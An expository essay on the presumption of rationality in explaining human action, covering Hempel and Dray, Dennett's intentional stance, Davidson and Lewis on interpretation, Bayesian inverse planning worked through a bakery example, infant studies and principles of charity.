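# The presumption of rationality in explanations of action, and what can defeat it

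## Explaining an action by beliefs, desires and goals

The presumption of rationality is the assumption that someone whose action we want to explain acted rationally, given what she believed and wanted. Historians rely on it when they explain a king's campaign, economists when they model what buyers choose, and everyone else when they wonder why a neighbour took the long way home. The presumption belongs to intentional explanations, which account for an action by the beliefs, desires and goals of the agent (whoever acts). Other kinds of explanation might cite the agent's upbringing, a drug or a blow to the head. Philosophers dispute whether the presumption is a necessary truth about minds, an empirical claim about people or a rule of method. It is less controversial that intentional explanations need some assumption of this kind. According to the entry on rationality in the Open Encyclopedia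 of Cognitive Science, the usual view is that anyone who attributes a belief or a desire to a creature also expects the creature to act rationally on it.

Suppose Ana lives two streets from a bakery. On Saturday morning she walks past it and goes on for another twenty minutes to a bakery on the far side of the park, because she wants rye bread and believes that only the far bakery sells it. Most people would accept that explanation and ask nothing more.

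The answer has three parts: a goal (rye bread), a belief about means (the far bakery is the place to get it) and an action (the walk). Wanting and believing are propositional attitudes, mental states whose content can be stated in a sentence, such as "only the far bakery sells rye". The walk does not follow from these two attitudes alone. Someone can want rye bread, believe that only the far bakery sells it, and still buy a white loaf at the near counter because she is half asleep. To derive the walk, we must also assume that Ana does what she believes will get her what she wants. Gregory Dawes, a philosopher who studies explanations that appeal to God, states this assumption as a premise. In the version of his argument given by the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2010), the last premise is that a rational agent never fails to choose the best means to her goal, and the conclusion is that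 she will perform the action in question.

The extra premise closes the gap in the argument, but it doesn't guarantee that the explanation is true. Suppose a parcel is waiting for Ana at the shop next to the far bakery, and she has forgotten about it. The parcel would be a good reason for the walk, but it has nothing to do with why she went. *Action Explanations Are Not Inherently Normative* (Grüne-Yanoff, 2008) requires both that the reasons cited brought the action about and that they make it intelligible how the agent's beliefs and desires led her to act in this way. The parcel fails the first condition. According to Kietzmann (2022), the standard view since Donald Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" has been that this condition is causal.

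### Hempel and Dray on the missing premise

In the 1950s and 1960s, Carl Hempel and William Dray disagreed about what sort of statement the premise about rationality is, as part of a dispute about history. Hempel held that to explain an event is to derive it from general laws and the particular circumstances, and that historians do this too, though only sketchily. Dray named this the covering law model and thought it badly suited to explaining what people do for reasons.

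For such actions Hempel proposed a pattern that he called Schema R. Baier (1985), in *Explaining the Actions of the Explainers*, quotes it in four lines, to which Ana's case is added here:

1. *A was in a situation of type C.* The situation includes Ana's goal and her belief about who sells rye, as well as the streets and the shops.
2. *A was a rational agent.* This is a claim about Ana, and it could be false.
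3. *In a situation of type C any rational agent will do x.* Any rational person with that goal and that belief will walk to the far bakery.
4. *Therefore A did x.* Ana walked to the far bakery.

Hempel's 1963 wording, which *Dray on Rational Explanation* (1966) reproduces, is a little more careful. In this version, A was a rational agent "at the time", and any rational agent will "probably" do x. Adding "at the time" allows for people who are usually rational but were not on this occasion. Adding "probably" weakens the inference, since the premises now make the walk likely without entailing it.

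Dray argued instead, in *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957), that when we ask for someone's reasons, we want to be shown that the action was "the thing to have done" for those reasons. His main example is Louis XIV, who in the summer of 1688 withdrew military pressure from Holland and so left William of Orange free to invade England. The historian G. M. Trevelyan called this the greatest mistake of Louis's life, but explained that Louis had calculated that a landing would plunge England into civil war and long troubles, and that he could conquer Europe in the meantime. Louis was wrong about England, but the withdrawal made sense given what he expected, and a reader who can work through his calculation understands why he ordered it.

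Dray allowed an explanation to cite a calculation that the agent never recited to herself, as long as she would have gone through it if she had had time, or if someone had later asked her to account for what she did. The historian asks whether the action was appropriate given the agent's beliefs, purposes and principles, however odd, and need not approve of it himself. But he must do more than record the reasons the agent gave. If Ana tells us that she crossed the park because it was Saturday, her action is still unexplained until we learn what Saturday has to do with it.

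Dray and Hempel differ over the general statement behind an explanation. For Hempel, it is an empirical generalisation about what rational agents do. For Dray, it is a "principle of action" of the form "in a situation of type C, the thing to do is x". If people in C fail to do x, a law that they always do it is false, but the principle can still hold and explain the actions that accord with it, though Dray allowed that a great many exceptions would count against it. Ordinary explanations often leave open which kind of statement the speaker has in mind. When Trevelyan remarks that it is no wonder King William, with his weak lungs, kept out of the London smoke, he could mean that anyone would have done so or that anyone sensible would.

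Hempel replied that a principle of action cannot explain why anybody did anything. If crossing the park is the thing to do, we have grounds for believing that it would have been rational for Ana to cross it, but not that she did. The principle is just as true on mornings when she stays in bed. To explain why she crossed, we also need the premise that she was disposed, at the time, to do the rational thing. Hempel seems to be right on this narrow point, but accepting it does not commit anyone to the rest of his theory. *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Wolf?*, a recent appraisal of Dray, credits critics like him with defeating the covering law model, and distinguishes using generalisations in history from accepting that model.

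Schema R is weak in claiming that *any* rational agent would have done the same. Baier tests this claim on Thomas Becket, Henry II's worldly chancellor, who became archbishop of Canterbury, gave up the chancellorship, began living austerely and turned against the king. David Hume attributed this to pride and ambition. He also told a story from before the appointment, in which Henry, riding through London with Becket, wrestled Becket's cloak off him to give it to a beggar. The story helps us understand Becket's break with the king. But keeping both offices and the king's friendship might have served his ambition just as well, and we would have understood that too. Baier concludes that reasons can make an action understandable without making it the only rational one. She adds that Becket seems to have been changing his aims and norms, while Hempel measures rationality against aims and norms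 he takes as given.

So someone's reasons often support a weaker conclusion than Schema R suggests. If two bakeries across the park sell rye at the same price and are equally far away, Ana's reasons explain why she went to one of them, but not why she chose the one on the left.

### What "rational" can mean

Part of the trouble is that "rational" covers several different things, and a person can have some of them without the others.

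The least demanding is goal-directedness. Ana is crossing the park to get something, unlike a sleepwalker who happens to wander across it. She would still be goal-directed if she crossed the park out of last year's habit, even though she wanted only to get home quickly with a loaf and knew that the near bakery now sold the same rye at the same price.

In that version she lacks instrumental rationality, which is choosing means that serve one's goals according to one's own beliefs. She has it in the original story, and would have it even if her belief were false, just as Louis did.

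Epistemic rationality concerns whether an agent formed her beliefs as the evidence and the rules of good reasoning require. Suppose the near bakery has had a large sign reading "rye bread" in its window for a month, and Ana has looked at it every morning but still believes the bakery has no rye. Her walk is a sensible way to get rye given that belief, but the belief itself is irrational. If the bakery had instead put the rye on its shelves only an hour ago, without a sign, her belief would still be false, but there would be nothing wrong with how she formed it.

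Economists usually require instead that preferences be consistent. Grüne-Yanoff lists the typical requirements: completeness, so that for any two options the agent prefers one or is indifferent, and transitivity, so that if she prefers the first option to the second and the second to the third, she prefers the first to the third. If Ana prefers rye to sourdough, sourdough to white, and white to rye, her preferences violate transitivity. On a morning when only two kinds are left, she takes the one she prefers, so an observer could notice the inconsistency only by comparing her choices over several mornings.

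Finally, "rational" may mean conforming to the best standards available, such as those of logic, probability theory and decision theory. But these standards can conflict. Suppose Ana values a rye loaf at 10, the near bakery's white loaf at 6 and no bread at 0. She has time for only one shop, and the far bakery sometimes runs out of rye. If she has no idea how often, maximin (choosing the option whose worst outcome is best) favours the near bakery, because 6 is better than 0, while maximax (choosing the option whose best outcome is best) favours the far one, because 10 is better than 6. If she knows the chance *p* of finding rye there, she can maximise expected utility, weighting each value by its probability. The far bakery is then worth 10*p*, so the walk is rational when *p* is above 0.6. Hempel granted, as Baier notes, that under uncertainty there may be no single rational course.

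An action can also be intelligible while falling well short of such standards. Grüne-Yanoff's example comes from villages in southern Germany in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The share of mothers who never breastfed varied by up to 30 per cent between neighbouring regions, and infant deaths varied with it. The villagers could presumably have seen the difference, but on the evidence he cites, most of them never weighed it up and did what the women around them did. Imitation is a poor way to decide how to feed a child, but knowing that the mothers imitated one another lets us understand what they did.

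When philosophers say that an intentional explanation presumes rationality, they first need the instrumental sense, in which the agent acts rationally *given* her beliefs and goals. Dray lets the historian work with the agent's mistaken beliefs, and Hempel, in a passage Baier quotes, does not require good reasons for her goals. Anyone who presumes more, for instance that Ana's beliefs fit her evidence, makes a further assumption and should argue for it.

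### A presumption that evidence can defeat

We accept the story about the rye without first testing Ana's rationality. We presume that she is rational unless we have a reason to doubt it. A presumption is a claim we may assume without evidence for it in the particular case. Whoever denies it has the burden of proof, as with the presumption of innocence in a criminal court.

A presumption is defeasible if it is justified until contrary evidence appears and can then be withdrawn. Withdrawing it does not show that anyone was wrong to rely on it earlier. Contrary evidence can show that Ana acted irrationally or that the usual grounds for presuming rationality do not hold in her case.

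Dray called the belief that people act for sufficient reason "a standing presumption", which takes contrary evidence in a particular case to defeat. If the first calculation that a historian tries doesn't fit the action, he looks for further and perhaps queer beliefs that would make it fit, and he turns to another kind of explanation only when this fails. As Dray put it, "We give reasons if we can, and turn to empirical laws if we must." As an example of when we must, he cites a historian of the English Interregnum who found no logic in the year before Charles II returned, when generals changed sides again and again, and who left that year to the psychologists. Dray called it "just a dogma" to insist that every action must have a rationale, however well hidden. But he set no theoretical limit to how far the presumption may lead an inquirer, and he noted that it can lead to unconscious motives.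 A historian may therefore never have to give it up if he keeps looking and is willing to attribute queer enough beliefs to the agent.

According to Dawes, intentional explanations of any agent's actions presume that "the agent will act rationally in order to attain her intended goal" (quoted in Monton's review of Dawes's *Theism and Explanation*). He accepts that this presumption is defeasible, and he wants to know whether it holds for God. But the presumption refers to an intended goal, and we may not know what that goal is, which is a problem in Ana's case too.

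A stranger who sees Ana pass one bakery and enter another, and who knows nothing else about her, learns very little about her reasons by presuming that she is rational. She may want rye, or exercise, or to avoid her former husband, who is the baker at the first. Each of these goals makes the walk rational, and the stranger could find a goal to suit any other route. Monton raises the same difficulty about God, since whatever happens, one can postulate a God who wanted exactly that. Dawes, as Philosophical Disquisitions reports, agrees that it is unacceptable to make up intentions after the fact to match what one observes, and he looks for independent constraints, one of which is the agent's rationality. By itself, this constraint does not exclude any walk, only combinations of a walk with certain beliefs and desires. For example, it excludes a woman crossing the park to the farther bakery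 when she wants only to get home quickly with any loaf and knows that the near bakery has plenty.

The presumption of rationality can be defeated, which makes it even harder for the stranger to infer Ana's goal from her walk. Perhaps she wanted a white loaf from the near bakery, but was thinking about something else and missed the door. She could have taken the same steps by pursuing one goal well or another badly, and the stranger needs to know more about her than the walk shows to tell which she did.

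## How the presumption turns behaviour into beliefs and goals

Ana's walk to the far bakery fits many pairs of belief and desire. She may want a white loaf and believe that the near bakery has shut for the week. She may even want to get home quickly with any loaf, if she has just moved to the area and believes that the way across the park is shorter. If the stranger knew either what Ana believed or what she wanted, he could often work out the other, but he knows neither.

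Davidson called such a pair of belief and desire a primary reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Donald Davidson*. In conversation we usually mention only one of the two. Ludwig, in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, gives the example "He thought she'd be impressed by flowers". This explains the flowers only because the hearer assumes that he wanted to impress her.

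The stranger doesn't even know which action he has to explain. In one of Davidson's examples, a man flips a switch, which turns on the light and also alerts a prowler in the bushes. This is a single event, but the man meant to turn on the light and didn't mean to alert the prowler, whom he didn't know about. Similarly, Ana is going to a bakery, passing a school and wearing out her shoes, and the stranger can only guess which of these she means to do.

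The presumption of rationality gives the stranger one constraint on two unknowns, Ana's belief and her desire. Daniel Dennett, Davidson and David Lewis all add assumptions about what people are likely to believe and want, and these do much to determine which belief and desire the stranger attributes to her.

### Dennett's intentional strategy

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes a way of predicting behaviour that he calls the intentional strategy, or adopting the intentional stance. He compares it with two others. We could predict what an alarm clock will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics, though this is seldom practical. Or we could ignore the gears and batteries and predict that it will ring at the time shown on the dial, because someone designed it to do that. When we cannot use the design either, we can treat the thing as an agent with beliefs and desires.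 Applied to Ana before she leaves the house on Saturday, the strategy has four steps:

1. *Treat her as a rational agent.* The observer simply decides to do this.
2. *Work out what she ought to believe,* given her place in the world and her purposes. She walks past the near bakery every day, so she ought to know roughly what it sells.
3. *Work out what she ought to want,* on the same considerations. She will want breakfast, and she will prefer a short walk to a long one if nothing else is at stake.
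4. *Predict that she will act to further these goals in the light of these beliefs.* With no more information than this, the observer should predict that she will go to the near bakery.

When a prediction fails, the observer has to work out which of his attributions to change. Dennett's rule for beliefs is to attribute to the agent every truth that bears on her interests and that her experience has made available to her. He admits that the rule attributes somewhat too much, since people forget things, and that it leaves out their false beliefs. To attribute a false belief, the observer needs to explain how the agent came to hold it, and most of the beliefs in that explanation will be true. A man in a bar may believe there is a snake on the next stool because he believes, correctly, that he seems to see one and that the stool is less than a yard away. Without such an explanation, we are also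 reluctant to accept that someone didn't know what was in front of her. Few of us would believe a witness who watched someone load a gun and then said she hadn't known it was loaded.

Suppose again that the near bakery has had a sign reading "rye bread" in its window for a month. Dennett's rule implies that Ana knows it sells rye. A simple desire for rye then no longer explains her walk, so the observer must either explain how she missed the sign or look for another desire.

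Dennett's rule for desires is similar. We start by attributing the desires that nearly everybody has, such as those for survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, which need no explanation. We then add desires for whatever the agent believes to be the best means to them. Strange or harmful desires need a special explanation, as false beliefs do, and very specific ones need language. Dennett doubts that we could attribute to anyone a desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette with French bread and a half bottle of chilled white Burgundy unless she had said so. He adds that speech can also mislead us, because people often have to ask for something more specific than they had in mind. A customer who asks for the seeded rye might have been happy with any dark loaf.

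As for the agent's reasoning, Dennett's observer starts by assuming that it is perfect and lowers his estimate as circumstances require.

The strategy rarely yields a single exact prediction, but it often narrows the possibilities enough to be useful. A typical chess position allows many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen have any merit, so an observer who treats the player as rational can ignore the rest. In another of Dennett's examples, an observer overhears Mrs Gardner on the telephone. The caller is coming home within the hour with the boss, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The observer predicts that a car will stop in the drive within the hour and that two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. A Martian who knew only physics could make the same prediction, but only by calculating an enormous number of interactions, including the braking that saves the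 car from a collision five miles away.

To predict an action, the observer starts from beliefs and desires, but to explain one he starts from the action. He has seen Ana cross the park, and he asks which beliefs and desires would have led him to expect it. He can cheat by choosing them to fit what he has already seen, as Dennett shows with the lectern in his lecture room. Suppose the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational lectern would then stay put, and it does. Dennett objects that we already knew it would stay put, so the belief and desire don't help us predict anything new. An observer who sees Ana cross the park and credits her with a desire to cross it can predict little more than he could before. If he credits her with a desire for rye bread, however, he can also predict that she will stop at the near bakery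 once she learns that it sells rye bread, and he may turn out to be wrong.

### Radical interpretation

Dennett's observer can ask Ana what she wants and understand the answer. Davidson considered an interpreter who cannot, because he knows neither what a speaker believes nor what any of her words mean. He called the interpreter's task radical interpretation. The difficulty resembles the one about belief and desire. Whether a speaker holds a sentence true depends both on what she believes and on what the sentence means in her language. If the interpreter knew either of these, he could infer the other. Ludwig and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describe a procedure that goes roughly as follows:

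1. *Find out which sentences the speaker holds true.* Davidson supposes that the interpreter can tell this from her behaviour before he understands any of the sentences.
2. *Note the circumstances in which she holds them true.* She repeatedly makes a certain sequence of sounds when there is a rabbit nearby.
3. *Presume that her beliefs are largely coherent and that those about her surroundings are mostly true.* If so, she probably believes that there is a rabbit nearby, and the interpreter can provisionally take the sounds to be about rabbits.
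4. *Test these meanings on more of what she says and does.* They will sometimes saddle her with odd beliefs, and the interpreter then adjusts the meanings, the beliefs or both until they settle down.

Suppose that one evening she sees a hare and makes the sounds she usually makes at rabbits. Her word may cover hares too, or she may have mistaken the hare for a rabbit in the bad light. The interpreter cannot tell which from this one remark. If she makes the same sounds at hares in broad daylight, he should take her word to cover hares too. If she comes closer and corrects herself, he should conclude that she made a mistake.

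The third step is Davidson's principle of charity. An interpreter cannot begin without it, because if the speaker might believe anything, any sounds could mean anything. On Davidson's account, later evidence can overturn any particular attribution, such as the mistake about the hare, but not the principle itself, because every interpretation presupposes it.

Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, imagines an interpreter who knows all the physical facts about a man called Karl, but nothing else specific to him. The interpreter knows how Karl's body moves, what light and sound have reached him, and what would have happened if they had been different. From these facts he has to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. At first he may not even assume that Karl signed a cheque, only that Karl's fingers moved along a certain path.

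Lewis thought that Davidson's method relied too heavily on language. The method he preferred starts with belief and desire, and treats speech at first as just more behaviour:

1. *Attribute beliefs and desires by two principles.* The Rationalization Principle requires attitudes that give Karl good reasons for what he did. Lewis hoped to state this in terms of decision theory, so that Karl's actual behaviour has at least as high an expected utility, by his own beliefs and desires, as anything else he could have done. The Principle of Charity requires that Karl believe and desire what he ought to.
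2. *Work out what Karl's sentences mean.* They should have meanings on which Karl and the people he talks to are, by and large, trying to speak truthfully.
3. *Restate Karl's beliefs and desires in his own language,* now that the interpreter understands it.

Lewis's version of charity allows for mistakes. He suggests that some common way of learning from experience should lead from our evidence to our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to his. Common basic values should likewise underlie our desires and his. In Ana's case, the interpreter would ask what someone who reasons as we do would believe about the near bakery after walking past it for a month. If the bakery had no sign and kept its rye in the back, that person could easily believe it had no rye.

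The Rationalization Principle could not do this alone. In *Radical Misinterpretation*, a defence of Lewis, Elliott distinguishes principles of fit, which relate attitudes to evidence and behaviour, from principles of humanity, which favour some beliefs and desires over others. Lewis held that the principles of fit leave people's beliefs and desires badly underdetermined. This is so even in his later work, where an attribution has to fit both what the agent did and how she would behave after other possible evidence. The stronger requirement still helps, because if Ana would stop at the near bakery on learning that it sells rye, we have a reason to doubt that she is out for exercise. But she would do the same if she did not care about bread and had a basic craving to visit any shop she had just learned something about. Her behaviour need not exclude this possibility. We can exclude it, if at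 all, because people do not have basic desires of that sort. Lewis similarly thought that a basic craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible.

Neither Davidson nor Lewis was offering a practical method for working out what other people believe and want. Davidson made no claim about what goes on in the minds of actual interpreters. Lewis wrote that he was asking how the physical facts about Karl determine his attitudes, not how we could find out about them, and he introduced the all-knowing interpreter to dramatise that question. An observer who has seen only one walk needs a method that works with very little evidence and indicates how confident to be in the result.

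### Inverse planning and the bakery in numbers

Psychologists have such a method. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, start from planning models, which computer scientists and economists use to calculate what an agent should do to reach a goal. They then run the calculation in reverse to infer the agent's goal from her actions.

The first step is to say how likely the agent would be to perform each action if she had a given goal:

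P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × utility of the action, given the goal)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". An action's probability is the right-hand side for that action divided by the sum of the right-hand sides for all the actions open to the agent. Utility is the value of the outcome minus the cost of getting it. The number β is the rationality parameter, which Baker and colleagues describe as the level of determinism in the agent's actions. If β is very large, the agent almost always takes the best option. If β is 0, every option is equally likely. A negative β would describe someone who tends to pick the worse option.

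The second step is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is how likely the observer thought the goal was before seeing the action. The rule gives a higher probability to goals that were likely to begin with and would have made the observed action likely.

Suppose the near bakery sells only white bread and the far one only rye, and Ana knows this. The observer knows she prefers one of the two, but not which. Her preferred bread is worth 4 to her and the other is worth 1. The effort of walking subtracts 1 from that value if she goes to the near bakery and 3 if she goes to the far one. If she prefers rye, going to the far bakery is worth 4 − 3 = 1 and going to the near one is worth 1 − 1 = 0. If she prefers white, going to the near bakery is worth 4 − 1 = 3 and going to the far one is worth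 1 − 3 = −2.

The observer starts from even odds and sees her go to the far bakery. With β = 1, someone who prefers rye goes far with probability exp(1) / (exp(1) + exp(0)), which is about 73%. Someone who prefers white goes far with probability exp(−2) / (exp(−2) + exp(3)), which is about 0.7%. The walk is over a hundred times as likely on the first hypothesis, so the observer should now be 99% confident that Ana prefers rye. For other values of β the same calculation gives very different answers:

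| β | Chance she goes far if she prefers rye | Chance she goes far if she prefers white | Probability that she prefers rye, after seeing her go far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.7% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 27% | 67% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| −1 | 27% | 99% | 21% |

At β = 0 the observer learns nothing about Ana's preference from seeing her cross the park, however many times she does it, because she would have been equally likely to cross it whichever bread she preferred. At β = 0.2 he learns a little each time, and if he sees her go far on three separate Saturdays and treats each as an independent choice, his confidence rises to about 90%. The presumption of rationality therefore makes the walk evidence about her goal. He need not presume that Ana is very rational, but the less rationality he can presume, the more walks he has to watch. If he knew that β was negative, he could still infer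 something, since he would take the long walk as a sign that she prefers white.

The observer's conclusion also depends heavily on what he thought beforehand. Suppose he has heard that nine in ten people on Ana's street prefer white, so he thinks there is only a 10% chance that she prefers rye. After seeing her go far, he should be about 92% confident that she prefers rye if he presumes strongly that she is rational (β = 1), but only 19% confident if he presumes it weakly (β = 0.2). One walk outweighs what he knew about the neighbourhood only if the presumption is strong.

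The effort of the walk matters too. At β = 1, if he starts again from even odds and sees Ana go to the near bakery, he should be only 79% confident that she prefers white. Rye lovers gain little from the long walk (1 versus 0), so on many mornings they will settle for white. White lovers have almost no reason to cross the park, so crossing it is much stronger evidence of a preference for rye than staying near is of a preference for white.

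The observer can be sure of Ana's preference and still be unsure what she will do. At β = 1, seeing her take one long walk makes him 99% confident that she prefers rye, but he should give only a 72% chance to her going far next Saturday.

It is also tempting to explain odd behaviour by assuming a low β, which means that the agent pursues her goals erratically. Baker and colleagues open with a woman who is walking down the street, suddenly stops, turns and runs the other way. If the observer assumes that she has one fixed destination, he can explain this only by giving her a low β. They therefore built two richer models, one in which goals can change along the way, so she may have changed her mind, and one that allows subgoals, so she may have gone to post a letter first. A model with a low β fits almost any path moderately well but none closely, while one with a high β fits direct paths very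 well and erratic ones badly. Dray's historian, who looks for further beliefs before he gives up on reasons, in effect keeps β high and enriches the agent's point of view. But the richer the goals he allows, the more easily he can explain any behaviour at all, as with the lectern, so he needs prior probabilities that make an extra subgoal for every detour unlikely.

The bakery example, like the 2009 models, assumes that the agent knows her surroundings. If Ana might be wrong about what the near bakery sells, the observer has to assign probabilities to pairs of beliefs and preferences, and her walk will favour several pairs. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended the method with a model that infers what an agent believes, wants and perceives together from how she moves.

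### Infants and adults as observers

Psychologists have tested whether people, including infants, reason this way. In 1995 György Gergely and colleagues showed twelve-month-olds an animation in which one shape made a detour past an obstacle to reach another. They then removed the obstacle and measured how long the infants looked at the shape's movements, assuming that infants look longer at what surprises them. The infants looked longer when the shape repeated the detour than when it went straight to its goal, although they had just seen the detour several times. This suggests that they expected the shape to take the direct path. Baker and colleagues summarise this and related work as showing that infants of six to twelve months could infer any one of the surroundings, the action and the goal from the other two.

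This is some evidence for a presumption of efficient action, but not for the attribution of beliefs. Gergely and colleagues proposed that infants take a "teleological stance", which relates an action directly to a goal and the physical situation. An infant who reasons this way expects the shape to avoid a wall because the wall is there, and does not need the idea that the shape believes it is there. Such an infant could not understand Ana's walk if Ana were mistaken about the rye.

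In a 2002 study by Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király, fourteen-month-olds watched an adult switch on a lamp with her forehead. The infants were more likely to use their own foreheads if her hands had been free than if she had been using them to hold a blanket around herself. The researchers interpreted this as evidence that the infants assumed someone who could have used her hands but didn't must have had a reason. Critics proposed that the infants were copying whatever movements their own bodies could match. Infants have to lean on their hands to bring their foreheads down to a lamp, and the adult had her hands on the table only when they were free.

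This dispute is part of a wider one about how infants understand goals. *The Relation Between Goal‐Predictive Gaze Behavior and Imitation* contrasts theories on which infants grasp goals through their own experience of moving with theories on which they rely on visible cues, such as whether a thing moves by itself or reaches the same end by different routes. It also describes a more recent view on which both contribute. Liu and Spelke (2016) likewise leave open whether infants' earliest understanding of agents centres on an assumption of efficiency, though they think that by age five children attribute beliefs and desires by assuming that people plan for the greatest benefit at the least cost. One advantage of using animated shapes to study this is that an infant has never moved like a circle on a screen, so her own experience of moving is a less obvious explanation of what she expects the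 circle to do.

In the first experiment that Baker and colleagues report, 16 adults from MIT's pool of volunteers watched a small circle move across a grid of 17 by 9 squares towards one of three marked goals. Each of the 99 animations stopped before the circle reached a goal, and the participants rated how likely each goal was.

The most telling comparison involves a wall that rises from the bottom edge of the grid, with goal A in the upper right corner and goal B in the lower right. When the wall is solid, the circle must go round the top to reach either goal. Participants rated A and B about equally likely while it did so, and became confident only when it had passed the wall and turned up or down. In another version, the wall has a gap in the middle. The circle moves exactly as before, but participants rated B much less likely while it was still on its way round, because a circle heading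 for B would have taken the short cut through the gap. They were comparing the path with a better one that the circle could have taken, and anyone who learns something from Ana's passing the near bakery must do the same.

Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with the predictions of the three inverse planning models (fixed goals, changing goals and subgoals) and of a simple rule of thumb that the goal is probably whatever the circle last moved towards. The model with changing goals matched the ratings best, with β at 2 and a probability of 0.25 that the goal changes after any given step. The value of β depends on the units of utility, so a β of 2 here does not mean that participants thought the circle twice as rational as Ana, whose β was 1. According to *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, later models of the same kind can closely match people's inferences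 about beliefs, preferences, costs, habits and even intelligence.

However, the experimenters had told participants that the circle was a member of an intelligent alien species, that it was moving towards a goal, and that it could pass through gaps but not walls. Participants therefore did not have to decide whether to treat it as an agent. The experiment is good evidence of how people infer a goal once they presume that an agent has one and pursues it sensibly, but much weaker evidence that they would presume this unprompted.

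Observers may reason this way without being justified, since a popular strategy may not work. Dennett's example is astrology, which plenty of people use to predict their friends' behaviour. He defends the intentional strategy on the grounds that it works with people almost all the time. Ludwig instead suggests that we can make plausible guesses about what other people are thinking because we know something about our own psychology and they have similar bodies and surroundings. That would help the stranger with Ana but would be much less help with real aliens, although the participants seem to have had no trouble judging imaginary ones.

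Even with Ana, the stranger can presume too much rationality. If he uses β = 1 when 0.2 would describe her better, he will be 99% confident after one walk when he should be 67% confident. He could correct this by watching her on mornings when he already knows which bread she prefers. If she prefers rye, she should make the long walk on about 73 Saturdays in 100 at β = 1, and on about 55 at β = 0.2. But he has to learn her preference without relying on her walks, and if he asks her, he is presuming that her answer is a sensible way of telling him what she wants.

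## How much rationality has to be presumed

Besides choosing a value of β, the stranger has to decide which standards of reasoning to hold Ana to, and how much evidence he needs before concluding that she has fallen short of them. Some principles of charity require so much evidence that he could never find her irrational.

### Five levels of strictness

Thagard and Nisbett (1983), in *Rationality and Charity*, rank principles of charity by how hard they make it to call people irrational. From the strictest down, the levels are:

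- *Level 5.* Never interpret people as irrational.
- *Level 4.* Do so only on overwhelming evidence.
- *Level 3.* Do so only with an empirically justified account of what people are doing when they depart from the standards of rationality.
- *Level 2.* Give no special favour beforehand to the interpretation that people are irrational.
- *Level 1.* Do not assume a priori (before looking at any evidence) that people are irrational.

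"Rational" here means conforming to the best available standards. Thagard and Nisbett apply each of the five levels separately to translating what people say, explaining how they reason and explaining what they choose, which yields fifteen principles. They defend level 3 and reject levels 4 and 5.

On translation, Thagard and Nisbett's main opponent is W. V. Quine, who advised translators to suspect a bad translation before suspecting a speaker of contradicting himself. They reply that one odd remark is no reason to give up a translation of "and" and "not" that has worked in a great many other cases. Hegel, for example, wrote that a moving thing is here and not here at the same moment. He meant to challenge the principle that contradictions cannot be true, so a translator who followed level 5 would have to remove the claim he was making. This is a good counterexample to a ban on translating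 people as contradicting themselves, but it is less clear that Hegel was irrational, since he had reasons for what he wrote.

Another of their examples, the Nuer of East Africa, is weaker. The Nuer reportedly affirm that swamp light is spirit but deny that spirit is swamp light. This breaks a law of logic only if "is" means "is identical with". Someone can say that ice is water but water isn't ice without contradicting herself.

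For reasoning, Thagard and Nisbett cite a study in which people read about a particularly squalid case of someone living on welfare. The readers' opinion of welfare recipients in general fell as much when the researchers described the case as highly atypical as when they described it as typical. This meets level 3's standard because we can say what the readers did instead of reasoning well. They generalised from one case and ignored how representative it was. Thagard and Nisbett also cite evidence that training improves people's statistical reasoning. This is hard to reconcile with level 5, since training cannot improve reasoning that has no faults.

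Thagard and Nisbett concede that the case for charity is stronger for choices. So many beliefs and desires may lie behind an action that some hidden one could always justify it. When people bet badly in experiments, for instance, critics suggest that the bettors wanted amusement or self-esteem rather than money. Thagard and Nisbett accept that this may be true but want independent evidence. Similarly, if Ana seems to want only to get home quickly with any loaf and still crosses the park, a level 5 interpreter can say that she must enjoy the walk. He would have a better case if she also went walking on days when she needed no bread.

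Levels 1 and 2 are too weak, in their view, because we should not call people irrational lightly. An interpreter could satisfy both and still call Ana irrational as soon as her route looked odd to him. Level 3 requires him to say what she is doing instead, for example following last year's habit, and to have evidence for it. It would be some evidence of habit if she also turned towards the park on mornings when she was going somewhere else.

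However, Level 3 may be slightly too strict. If a cashier adds up five prices and gets the wrong total, we know she made a mistake, even if we never find out at which step. A defender of Level 3 could answer that "she wasn't paying attention" is a sufficient account, but an interpreter could say that about almost any mistake.

### Allowing for ordinary mistakes

The five levels mostly concern when to give up the presumption, but philosophers also disagree about what to presume. Davidson, Dennett and others, as Grüne-Yanoff reads them, hold that when we explain an action by someone's attitudes, we must attribute as much rationality to her as possible. He calls this the "rationality requirement" and rejects it.

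Suppose the far bakery has been out of rye for three Saturdays in a row, and Ana knows this has no bearing on whether it will have any today. She crosses the park anyway because, she tells a neighbour, it is bound to have some this time. An interpreter who must make her as rational as possible will look for a better reason, and may suppose she has heard about a delivery. But most of us have felt that a run of bad luck had to end, so we understand her without assuming she heard about a delivery.

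The principle of humanity, which Richard Grandy introduced in *Reference, meaning, and belief* (1973), permits the simpler explanation. According to MDWiki's *Principle of humanity*, an interpreter assumes that a speaker's beliefs and desires are connected to one another and to reality in some way. He then attributes to her, in Dennett's phrase, "the propositional attitudes one supposes one would have oneself in those circumstances". Lander University's *The Principle of Charity* distinguishes charity, which aims to maximise truth, from humanity, which aims to maximise intelligibility. If the interpreter would probably have made a mistake in Ana's place, he should expect her to make it too.

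Davidson's principle of charity also allows somewhat for circumstances. Grüne-Yanoff recounts Davidson's example of a man who looks at a ketch and believes it is a yawl, perhaps because someone he had good reason to trust taught him the wrong way to tell the two boats apart. Davidson would not count this mistake against the man's rationality. The two principles differ more clearly on mistakes like Ana's, which are common even though nobody has a good reason to make them.

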